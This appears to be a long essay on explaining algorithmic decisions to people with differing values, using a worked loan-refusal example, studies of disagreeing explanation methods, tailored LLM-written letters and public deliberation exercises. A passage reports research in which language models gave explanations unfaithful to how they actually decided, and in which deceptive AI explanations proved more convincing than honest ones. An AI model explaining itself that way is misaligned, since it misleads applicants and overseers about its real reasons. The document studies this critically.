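Defenders of public reason can reply that it excludes arguments rather than people. An applicant who dislikes statistical decisions for religious reasons can still object that the system ignored relevant facts about her, an objection that people of any religion could accept. Defenders can also reply that any workable theory has to exclude something, such as the landlord's religious favouritism. Both replies are fair, but they don't stop a company from choosing what to exclude in its own favour. As a safeguard, Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, suggests that whoever excludes a claim should identify it publicly, give the reason, say who made the decision, record the dissent where that is safe, and offer a way to appeal.

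### Who chose the categories?

Mushkani's main, more radical argument is that people can share values, and even agree on how to weigh them, but still disagree about the categories a system uses to describe the world. An explanation that uses those categories is then already biased toward one side before anyone has discussed values.

One of Mushkani's examples is a project to predict how inclusive city streets are. The researchers interviewed 28 people and recruited 12 for focus groups, where they rated 20 streets at three points each. The researchers trained a model on images of these 60 locations and applied it to about 45,000 street images. Participants had associated inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging. A photograph can show a ramp or a bench, but not whether people stare at a woman in a headscarf, so the model's scores can drift towards measuring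 how attractive a street looks.

Suppose a city uses such a model to choose which streets to improve, and a resident asks why hers isn't on the list. An official truthfully answers that its trees and wide pavements gave it a high score for inclusivity. The resident wants the city to be inclusive too, but she feels unwelcome on that street. The answer relies on the assumption that a camera can record inclusivity. If the city lets her dispute only the score, she can't challenge that assumption.

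Mushkani calls this problem ontological flattening and gives four conditions for diagnosing it:

- People dispute the original concept, or its meaning depends on context or history.
- The system reduces it to a fixed category, measure or target.
- The reduction hides disagreement, uncertainty or context.
- The people affected have no meaningful way to challenge or revise it.

The same thing could happen to Nora. "Career gap" can cover illness, unemployment, prison and caring for a dying parent. Nora and the company may both value reliability, but if she spent two years nursing her father, she may see those years as evidence of her reliability, while the system counts them only as time away from work. She would learn from a feature-based explanation that the gap lowered her score, and from a counterfactual explanation that a shorter gap would have raised it. Both repeat the classification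 she rejects. She could at least learn from a design explanation who chose the category and why.

This is a difficulty for Rawls, Sunstein and Binns, because people need some common description of a case before they can agree about it. Sunstein partly recognises this when he says that lawyers construct their categories rather than find them. Binns also expects a bank to justify the assumptions built into its model, but the bank can justify a category to a refused applicant without giving her any power to change it.

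Mushkani therefore separates outcome pluralism, where a system offers diverse answers, from procedural pluralism, where the people affected have a say in its categories and evidence. If company X let Nora choose among five explanations, all based on the same four features, it would achieve only outcome pluralism.

Taken too far, this criticism would rule out every explanation, because every explanation needs categories. Mushkani accepts that systems have to simplify. Simplifying is legitimate when the system has a limited scope, its makers document their reasons and the alternatives they know about, and the people affected can appeal or ask for changes. By this standard, company X may count career gaps, but it must let Nora argue that her two years should not count as a gap.

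The evidence for the wider theory is limited. The street project is one of three cases, all from Mushkani's own research on cities and images, and Mushkani presents them as illustrations. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed remedies improve decisions. "Inclusive" is also unusually open to interpretation. People have less to argue about in a lender's record of late payments, although a borrower might still object if the lender counted a payment delayed by a bank error.

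Institutions can't wait until everyone accepts their categories. Mushkani recommends what he calls provisional consensus, in which institutions decide, give public reasons, record dissent and reopen the matter when people's experience conflicts with the system's outputs.

### What people would have to agree on

None of these approaches needs all four kinds of agreement. The table shows what people would have to agree on for each one to work.

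| Approach | Which values count | What they mean | Which gives way in a conflict | What explanation a case requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus (Rawls, Gabriel) | Yes | Yes, closely enough to guide designers | Only if the principles are meant to settle conflicts | No |
| Incompletely theorised agreement on cases (Sunstein) | No | No | Only in the case at hand | Yes |
| Public reason (Binns) | Yes, among reasonable people | Roughly | No, if they could accept the reasons for the choice | No, if they could accept the reasons for it |
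| Provisional consensus (Mushkani) | Only equal standing and basic rights | No | No | No, but they need an accepted way to decide and revise it |

The published principles come closest to what an overlapping consensus needs, but people disagree about what the principles mean. Under public reason, the company only has to give Nora reasons she could reasonably accept for how it weighs fairness against privacy, even if she would weigh them differently. Provisional consensus needs the least agreement about values, but it works only if people trust the procedure enough to keep using it after a decision goes against them.

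Sunstein's approach suits designers best where people already agree about the result, as they might about Marta's letter. Her agency can't seek agreement on each of 100,000 letters a year, but it could do so for a few common kinds of refusal and what to tell claimants in each group. Caseworkers, lawyers and claimants could support those letters for different reasons. They would still need a way to change the groups, because a fruit picker who works every summer may not accept that her income is "irregular".

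## How can one decision be explained to people with different values?

A bank that wants people with different values to accept its explanations must decide what to write. Its applicants, other customers and regulator want different things from an explanation of the same decision, and some of those things conflict. A hypothetical loan refusal illustrates the conflicts.

Ines asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank's model gives every applicant a score, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Everyone starts with 30 points. The model adds 1 point for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 2 for each $1,000 of card debt, adds 4 for each year at the applicant's current address (up to five years), and adds 12 for having a savings account with the bank.

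| | Ines | Her points | Average applicant | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 30 | | 30 |
| Income | $30,000 | 30 | $36,000 | 36 |
| Card debt | $8,000 | −16 | $7,000 | −14 |
| Time at address | 1 year | 4 | 3 years | 12 |
| Savings account | No | 0 | One in four has one | 3 |
| Total | | 48 | | 67 |

Many real credit models are much harder to follow, but the bank would face most of the same choices even with this one, which anybody can check by hand.

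### Five aims and five explanations

The bank might want to help Ines reapply, expose any discrimination, protect other customers' privacy, stop people gaming the system, or let a regulator audit it. The table gives the explanation that would serve each aim best if the bank cared about nothing else.

| Aim | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Help Ines reapply | You scored 48 and needed 60. If you paid off $6,000 of your card debt and nothing else changed, you would score 60. |
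| Expose discrimination | Compared with the average applicant, you lost most points for your short time at your address. Last year we approved 70% of applicants born in this country and 50% of those born abroad. If we had ignored time at address and approved the same number of people, the figures would have been 66% and 62%. |
| Protect other customers' privacy | We considered your income, your card debt, your time at your address and whether you have a savings account with us. |
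| Prevent gaming | Your income is too low for the amount you already owe. |
| Let a regulator audit the system | The whole scoring rule, the data behind it, Ines's record as the bank held it, and approval and default rates for each group. |

Some of these are easy to reconcile. Ines's own data is enough to show her how to improve her score, so helping her reapply needn't expose anyone else's. The regulator also needs the group figures, but it can receive them and the scoring rule in confidence, so sharing them doesn't make the system easier to game.

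Other aims conflict. Ines could also reach 60 by opening a savings account with one dollar in it, which would be far cheaper than paying off $6,000. Suppose the account predicts repayment only because careful people tend to save. Opening one wouldn't make Ines more careful, and if the bank told every refused applicant about it, the account would soon predict very little. But if the bank keeps quiet, Ines may struggle to pay off a debt that she didn't need to pay off. The bank might do better to drop the savings account from the model, even if that makes the model somewhat less accurate, than to depend on a factor that predicts repayment only while it is secret.

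Exposing discrimination can conflict with privacy when a group is small. Only three applicants in Ines's town, including Ines, were born abroad. If the bank published the town's approval rates and the rate for that group was zero, she would know that the other two had also been refused.

There is a less obvious conflict between helping Ines reapply and exposing discrimination. The advice about her card debt is true and useful, but it draws her attention away from the address rule, which is the part she might have grounds to complain about. She could follow the advice, get the loan a year later and never learn that the rule affects people born abroad more than others. (The approval rates wouldn't prove that the rule is unfair. For that, she would also need to know how often each group repays, and which measure of fairness to use.)

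*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges values in a circle to help designers anticipate such conflicts. Values with a common motive are next to each other, and competing values are on opposite sides. Privacy, security and performance are opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness, non-discrimination and the public interest are opposite contestability, human control and human agency. The paper's example is a life insurer that uses applicants' medical histories. Some explanation methods compare an applicant with people in the training data, so explaining why the insurer refused one applicant could reveal another person's illness.

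A designer at Ines's bank who used the circle would expect two of the conflicts, because it places explainability opposite both privacy and security, which Yurrita and colleagues treat as including resistance to manipulation. The circle is less helpful about discrimination. It places fairness opposite contestability, yet Ines would need evidence that the bank treats people born abroad unfairly to contest her refusal. The circle works better as a checklist of values to compare than as a way to predict which ones will conflict.

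### Why the method doesn't choose for the designer

The bank can't avoid these decisions by leaving them to explanation software. Suppose it chooses a counterfactual explanation. At least four single changes would bring Ines's score to exactly 60.

| Change | What it would mean for Ines |
|---|---|
| Pay off $6,000 of card debt | Hard on her income, but it would leave her better able to repay the loan |
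| Earn $12,000 more a year | A 40% raise |
| Stay at her address for three more years | Free but slow, and her landlord may not let her |
| Open a savings account | Almost free, but no evidence that she would repay |

She could also combine them, for instance by paying off $3,000 and earning $6,000 more. Programs often look for the smallest change, but someone has to specify whether three years counts as a smaller change than $6,000. Designers with different values could all give Ines accurate information and still choose different explanations. One who wants to save her money would pick the savings account, one who wants her to be able to afford the loan would pick the debt, and one who thinks she should decide for herself would list several options.

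Feature-based explanations involve a similar choice. SHAP would compare Ines with the average applicant. LIME estimates how much the score would change if each fact changed a little. Both are easy to work out for a model this simple.

| Fact | Points compared with the average applicant | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Time at address | −8 | +4 for another year |
| Income | −6 | +1 for another $1,000 |
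| Savings account | −3 | +12 for opening one |
| Card debt | −2 | −2 for another $1,000 |

If the bank had room for only two reasons, it would name her address and income if it used the comparison, but her savings account and address if it used the slopes. Income would drop from second place to last. The order of the slopes also depends on the units, because another $10,000 of income would add 10 points, more than another two years at her address would.

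The name for this difficulty comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). One of the paper's measures of agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. For Ines's top two features, agreement is 1/2, because only the address is in both explanations' top two. If a shared feature must also have the same rank, agreement falls to zero.

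Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

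Later work suggests that better software won't solve the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, as they do for Ines, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a method is faulty. It also cites a proof that no method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties.

Explanation methods can disagree widely on real credit data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model from 32,581 loan applications and compared the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest overall. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh for SHAP. The choice of method would matter little to a bank that gave ten reasons for a decision, but the law often requires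 only a few.

Sometimes it is unclear why explanation methods disagree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that sorting ages into bands affects SHAP and LIME differently, and gives three possible reasons but cannot tell which is right. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends showing such conflicts openly. In its credit example, three methods agreed about the length and size of the loan, but two found an effect for some age groups where the third found almost none. An analyst could treat the effect of age as uncertain, but an applicant who asked whether the bank had refused her because of her age would want a more definite answer.

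*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would help the bank avoid giving conflicting explanations of the same decision. However, two methods can agree on an explanation that doesn't help the person who receives it.

Pratama and Tseng found a case in which an accurate explanation could be unhelpful. A past default had almost no influence in their model, ranking 16th of 17 features, because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. Telling an applicant that her grade was too low would describe the model correctly but leave out the default that had lowered the grade. No method can detect this omission by examining only the model, because the lender worked out the grade before the model used it.

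Researchers have given designers little help with such choices. Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024), in *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, started with 410 papers and kept 77 that discussed ethics in connection with explainable AI. They sorted the 77 into five categories by how seriously each paper dealt with ethics. Fifty were in the two shallowest categories, and many of these mentioned ethics only in the abstract or introduction, as a reason for the work. Only six used ethical analysis throughout the design of a method. Since the search was for papers that mention ethics, the subject probably gets even less attention in explainable AI research as a whole.

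Practitioners don't seem to fill the gap. In *Position*, a paper about the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly half because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method. The sample is small, but it suggests the reasons a bank gives Ines could depend on which method its engineers found easiest to implement.

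### Four ways to design the explanation

The bank could send everyone the same short letter, containing only what nearly all applicants want: the decision, the facts behind it, the main reasons and a way to correct mistakes. This treats applicants equally and is easy for a regulator to check. But such a letter tends to leave out whatever people disagree about, just as reviewers of AI principles leave out contestability when they keep only the most common principles. Few applicants would ask for approval rates by country of birth, so the letter would probably omit them, and Ines wouldn't discover the effect of the address rule. If the bank included everything anyone wanted, the letter would run to several pages and few people would finish it.

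Another option is to write different explanations for different stakeholders. Yurrita and colleagues distinguish developers, auditors, experts in the field (such as doctors or insurers) and decision subjects, and match each group with suitable documents and tools. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers ask who needs the explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. At Ines's bank, the regulator would get the full file, a loan officer would get the score with its main reasons, and Ines would get advice about reapplying.

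Giving different readers separate explanations resolves the conflicts that arise only when everyone reads the same document, but it leaves some people knowing less than others. Dhar and colleagues warn that developers and auditors typically get detailed accounts while the people affected get vague ones. In their example, a hospital explains a patient's risk of readmission to the doctor, who has to act on it, but gives the patient no explanation.

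People in the same role can also have different values. Ines may want to know about discrimination, while another refused applicant may only want to know how to get the loan. Yurrita and colleagues accept that tailoring information to stakeholders doesn't settle conflicts between values, and want stakeholders to discuss those conflicts together. A bank could at least let Ines ask for the loan officer's version and any part of the regulator's version that doesn't reveal other customers' data.

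The bank could also tell people which values it built into the system, as Dhar and colleagues recommend. For example, it might tell Ines that about one in five borrowers with a score of 60 fail to repay, and that it set the pass mark there because it considers a default four times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid. (With that ratio, the calculation from Nora's case gives a cut-off of one in five.) It might add that it uses time at address because this improves its predictions, even though it lowers the approval rate for people born abroad. Ines could then argue that the bank has its priorities wrong.

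Such statements can easily mislead. A bank that wants to avoid losses could say that it refuses people to protect them from debt, and Ines would have no way to check. Even an honest bank may find the statement hard to write, since some features are in a model only because the data were available. A bank's lawyers would probably also object to a sentence admitting that a rule disadvantages people born abroad, so the applicants who most need that sentence are unlikely to get it unless the law requires it.

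The remaining option is to design the explanation mainly to help people contest the decision. Suppose Ines had lived at her previous address for nine years and moved only because the landlord sold the building. The model counts only her one year at the new address. To challenge this, she needs to know that her address mattered, what evidence would help and whether anyone has the power to make an exception. Yurrita and colleagues would also have the bank tell her which decisions people can contest, who is accountable for them, whether someone else can act on her behalf and what kind of review she will get.

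A person may care more about getting an exception than an explanation. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, using scenarios that included credit scoring. Participants saw AI as a decision-maker that follows rigid criteria and can't handle subjective or morally complex judgements. They feared losing what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability", the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

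Flexibility also has drawbacks. The bank has to pay reviewers, and confident applicants with free time will use them most. A reviewer who can make an exception for Ines can also make one for a friend or be harder on people with foreign names, and banks adopted scoring models partly to prevent this. As in Marta's case, appeals also help only one person at a time, so the bank could make a hundred exceptions to the address rule without reconsidering it.

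Even so, contestability seems the best starting point, because people can use it whatever their values are. It also helps the bank decide what everyone's letter has to contain, since Ines can't dispute a fact or a rule that she doesn't know about. A letter designed this way might read:

> We refused your application because you scored 48 and needed 60. Compared with the average applicant, you lost most points for your time at your address (one year) and your income ($30,000). Paying off $6,000 of card debt would bring your score to 60. We count time at address because it helps us predict repayment, although it lowers the approval rate for people born abroad. If any of these facts is wrong or gives a misleading picture of you, you can tell us within 60 days, and a loan officer who can change the decision will look at your case.

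This explanation is short enough to send to everyone and partly serves most of the five aims. But it doesn't mention the savings account, so the bank has put preventing gaming ahead of telling Ines about her cheapest option. A bank with other priorities could reasonably mention it.

### Letters from a language model

With a language model, the bank wouldn't have to send everyone the same letter. Ines could say she was worried about discrimination and get an explanation focused on the address rule, while someone else could get advice about debt. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar framework, in which other methods first produce an explanation that is faithful to the model and a language model then puts it into words non-experts can follow. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trains a model separately for the correctness of its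 explanations and for their tone, so a company can change the tone for each audience.

Keeping the tone separate is sensible, but Ines and the other applicant need different facts as well as different wording. Once a language model selects the facts, the bank has to make sure the selection is still accurate.

Pratama and Tseng tested the simpler task of putting a fixed list of reasons into words. They gave a small language model the four most important factors in a loan decision, with the direction of each effect, and instructed it to translate them rather than draw its own conclusions. In the case they checked, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The language model's explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, but according to SHAP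 and LIME, all three had slightly reduced it. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk about three times as much as any other factor.

This was one case from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often the best current models make such mistakes. But a bank could use the remedy with any model. Before the bank sends a letter, a program checks that every factor the letter names was on the list, that each has the right direction and that the most important one appears. If the letter fails, the bank sends a standard one instead. Pratama and Tseng note that these checks would have caught the mistake in their example.

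The problem is harder when the language model makes the decision, because there may be no list to check against. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explain their own decisions accurately. Each model decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its decision on a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removed, (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *b* is their accuracy with it. For example, an improvement from 80% to 84% would score 20%.

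The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. Each model's explanations were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. But it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

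A lender that did the same would tell Ines it had refused her because of a general rule, then break that rule for the next applicant. Even the lowest of these error rates would be a serious problem for a bank that sends 100,000 letters a year. The predictors in the study were AI models too, so the results don't show how much a person would learn from the explanations.

Even an accurate letter could persuade Ines more than it informs her. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

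None of the explanations made people noticeably more accurate. People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI's prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone, and the increase seemed to be at least as large when the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further. So a bank can't assume its letters are harmless just because nobody wrote them to persuade. If fluent text affects refused applicants in the same way, some will accept mistakes they would otherwise have questioned.

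However, Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people understood a model's reasoning much better when a language model turned the SHAP results into a story. They also report that personalised messages are often more persuasive than general ones, though not in every study. Tailoring Ines's letter could therefore make it both easier to understand and more persuasive.

Persuasion is most dangerous when the explanation is false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations from GPT-3, a much older model. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. A bank that adjusted its letters to reduce complaints could gradually start misleading customers without anyone intending it, because the letters that produced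 the fewest complaints might be the ones that hid the best grounds for complaining.

Language models may also tailor explanations without being asked. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five models explain identical decisions, including credit decisions, about people whose names or descriptions suggested different groups. The explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, as well as in tone and complexity. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the main test was whether the differences were larger than zero, and almost any two texts differ a little. A fairer test would compare these differences with those between explanations for two names from the same group. Until then, a bank should at least check whether its model writes longer or politer letters to some groups than to others.

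*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than faithful reports of how it reasoned. That suits a doctor, who can compare the argument with the patient's test results. Ines can't evaluate an argument about her loan unless she has the facts and the score behind it. The bank could give every applicant the same fixed record and let the language model answer questions about it. Tailoring would then affect what Ines reads first without changing what she can find out.

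None of these experiments tested explanations tailored to a listener's values, so it is unclear whether tailoring would inform applicants or mainly reassure them. A bank could find out by planting mistakes, such as a wrong address or a paid debt listed as unpaid, in some invented refusals and asking volunteers to review them. If volunteers with tailored letters found more mistakes than those with the standard letter, that would suggest tailoring informs them. If they found fewer but felt more satisfied, the bank should use the standard letter.

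## How can the people affected help to choose the values?

Ines's bank left the savings account out of its letter because it cared more about preventing gaming than about showing her the cheapest way to qualify. No applicant had a say in that choice. The bank could ask applicants what they want from an explanation, or go further and let them decide what goes into one. Asking them is a form of value elicitation, which means finding out what people value and how strongly, by survey, interview, choice task or discussion. It can inform the bank's decision without giving applicants any power over it.

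### Designing around values, step by step

Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s so that engineers could consider values while a system is still easy to change. Designers who use it move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical work as they learn more.

At Ines's bank, the conceptual work would start with a list of the people the scoring system affects. Friedman distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. If a loan officer types in Ines's details, he is a direct stakeholder and she is an indirect one, so a bank that tests its software only with users would not hear from her. The designers would then define the values at stake for each group and note where those values might conflict.

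In the empirical work, the designers might interview refused applicants and watch what people do with the letter. The technical work examines what the software makes easy or impossible. For instance, if the scoring program stores only the total, nobody can tell Ines which facts lowered it, even if the bank values openness. The designers then change the software, test it with people again and revise their definitions if the results surprise them.

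An early application concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers. Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten first worked out what informed consent to a cookie would involve. They compared existing browsers with that standard, then built and tested a display for the Mozilla browser that showed cookies as they arrived. It helped that medicine had already made informed consent fairly specific, since fairness in lending has no definition as settled.

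The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes how designers translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements that someone can check. The bank might translate fairness into the norm that applicants should be able to correct a misleading picture of themselves, and that norm into a requirement that the letter name every fact that lost the applicant more than five points compared with the average. Ines's letter would then name her address (8 points) and her income (6). With a one-point threshold, it would also name her card debt and her missing savings account. People who agree about fairness, and even about the norm, could still disagree about the threshold, because it determines whether the bank reveals the easy way to qualify.

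Value-sensitive design requires designers to consult stakeholders, but it doesn't specify how much weight their answers should have. In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected that researchers who start from a list of values may find only the values on that list, and recommended starting with people's own experiences instead. That is good advice for designing explanations, but people's first answers can also mislead designers.

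### Why direct questions can mislead

Requirements elicitation, the work of finding out what a software system must do, is hard to do for explanations. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026), eight practitioners at Daimler Truck worked on requirements for the explanations a truck safety system should give. They had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and while brainstorming they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. When they later checked whether the requirements were adequate, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone. The study shows only that colleagues at one company can disagree about what they are trying to specify. It doesn't show what drivers or cyclists would want, because all eight participants worked in engineering or research.

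Asking the people who will receive the explanations creates different problems. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes two biases that earlier studies identified. Hypothetical bias arises because people have to imagine a situation they aren't in. The "why-not mentality" is a tendency to accept any explanation offered because its drawbacks don't come to mind. If the bank asked Ines whether she would like to see the scoring rule, the approval rates and the source of the data, she might say yes to all three and then never finish reading the five-page letter that resulted.

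This probably inflates support for explanations in surveys that cover nothing else. Choice tasks like those in the Danish hospital survey reduce the problem by making people give something up. The bank could tell applicants that the letter has room for two items and ask which two they would keep. Some researchers have looked for signs of confusion in biometric data instead of asking questions, but Obaidi and colleagues report that these signals don't yet reliably predict when people need an explanation.

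In an earlier industrial case study, Obaidi and colleagues compared interviews, focus groups and surveys as ways of finding out what people need explained. Interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent, while surveys collected the most needs overall but with more repetition. The order of questions also mattered. The researchers collected more needs, and a wider variety, when they showed people a classified list of possible needs after letting them answer freely.

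The bank could use the same order, first asking refused applicants what they wanted to know when they opened the letter, and only then showing them a list that included, say, who has the power to change the decision. Some people would recognise a need they hadn't been able to put into words. Others would agree to an item only because they saw no reason not to. A longer list of needs is therefore not necessarily better, and the bank should record which needs people raised unprompted.

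Sometimes the right response to a request for an explanation is to change the system. Obaidi and colleagues list this as one type of requirement, alongside replying to the user and adding an explanation to the software. For example, if the bank stopped counting savings accounts, it would no longer have to decide whether to tell people about them.

Timothée Schmude and colleagues came closer to consulting the people affected in a 2025 study. They let people without AI expertise ask questions about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know why an organisation was using the system at all, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. A bank that offers only feature-based explanations may therefore disappoint the most worried applicants. But like participants in the other elicitation studies, these people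 supplied information for designers and had no control over how the designers used it.

### Which values do people consider wiser?

People who ask for an "honest" letter may want different things from it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to describe values precisely enough to show such differences. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because being open matters only as a means to meeting there.

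They tested the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant gave a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card" that the participant could edit. An answer about honesty could lead to several different cards, including one about matching claims to the evidence and another about noticing how the listener might misinterpret them.

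GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. Here, a value is wiser than another if it clarifies what was important about the other value or balances it against other concerns. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

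To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that originally ranked web pages by the links to them. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. Suppose some people discussing Nora's rejection judge that giving her the facts in time to correct them is wiser than just giving her the facts, and others judge that letting her say what the facts mean is wiser still. Both judgements would raise the rank of the last value, even if few people had proposed it.

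About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that one value, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. It was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. If this happened generally, people who had been refused loans could influence the design of refusal letters without anyone appointing them as experts, but the finding covers only one value in one scenario.

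The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 was told to write them so that each change would seem a plausible gain in wisdom, which makes it easier for participants to agree that it was one. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by telling other participants a story in which the change goes the opposite way and seeing how many approve of that too.

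The moral graph is also least helpful for the hardest conflicts. Participants couldn't reconcile a pair of values about 4% of the time, and the graph omits those pairs. Klingefjord and colleagues also say it isn't suited to questions about who wins and who loses. Whether Nora may read Aron's file is partly such a question. The graph could show them considerations that neither had thought of, but the decision might still require a vote or a ruling.

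### What did the British juries change?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped to commission the citizens' juries that preferred accuracy in medicine and explanations in hiring. It did so while writing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The juries are the clearest case of public deliberation contributing to rules about explanations themselves.

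The main lesson in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) was that the importance and purpose of an explanation depend on the context. The ICO therefore considered giving organisations a list of explanation types to choose from, rather than one standard. According to National Technology News' *ICO Alan Turing Institute AI Guidance Consultation*, the ICO told organisations in its draft guidance that no single approach fits every decision, and described several types of explanation. The final version, published in May 2020, describes six types. The wording for Nora is illustrative.

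| Type | What Nora might hear |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Your career gap lowered your score more than anything else. |
| Responsibility | The head of recruitment approved the system, and this person can review your case. |
| Data | We used the dates and job titles in your CV, and nothing from social media. |
| Fairness | We check every quarter whether the system recommends qualified men and women at the same rate. |
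| Safety and performance | In our last test, the system agreed with our recruiters in 85% of cases. |
| Impact | Before using the system, we considered how it might affect people returning to work. |

The jurors' influence on this list is easy to trace, but they didn't write it or vote on it. After the juries, the ICO held three round tables where data scientists, executives, lawyers and other professionals commented on the jurors' conclusions and an outline of the guidance. The ICO adopted the jurors' general point about context, but it didn't turn their votes into rules and kept its own view of medicine. Most jurors had chosen an unexplained system in both medical cases, yet the ICO stressed the importance of inherently explainable systems in its draft and worked through the explanation of a cancer diagnosis in an annexe to the final guidance.

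The guidance has never been binding. It was still online in July 2026, when the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* described it as good practice rather than a statutory code. Its future is uncertain, however, because by December 2025 the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* carried a notice that it was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) reports that the ICO published separate draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. The consultation was due to close on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

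The ICO has kept using juries for other subjects. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Citizens' Juries on New Routes to Viable Online Advertising* describes discussions in July 2025 among 32 people in Cardiff, Glasgow and Middlesbrough about how much control people should have over data used for online advertising.

### A constitution written by the public

The largest recent experiments in collective decision-making concern how chatbots should behave. One of them used Constitutional AI, which trains a language model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. The AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited members of the public to write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

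The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. They used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

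The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The researchers used this score, called group-aware consensus, instead of simply choosing the statements with the most votes. Its effect is easier to see with invented figures for a refusal letter, where two-thirds of applicants are in group 1 and one-third are in group 2.

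| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the letter under 100 words | 90% | 30% | 70% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Name someone who can change the decision | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

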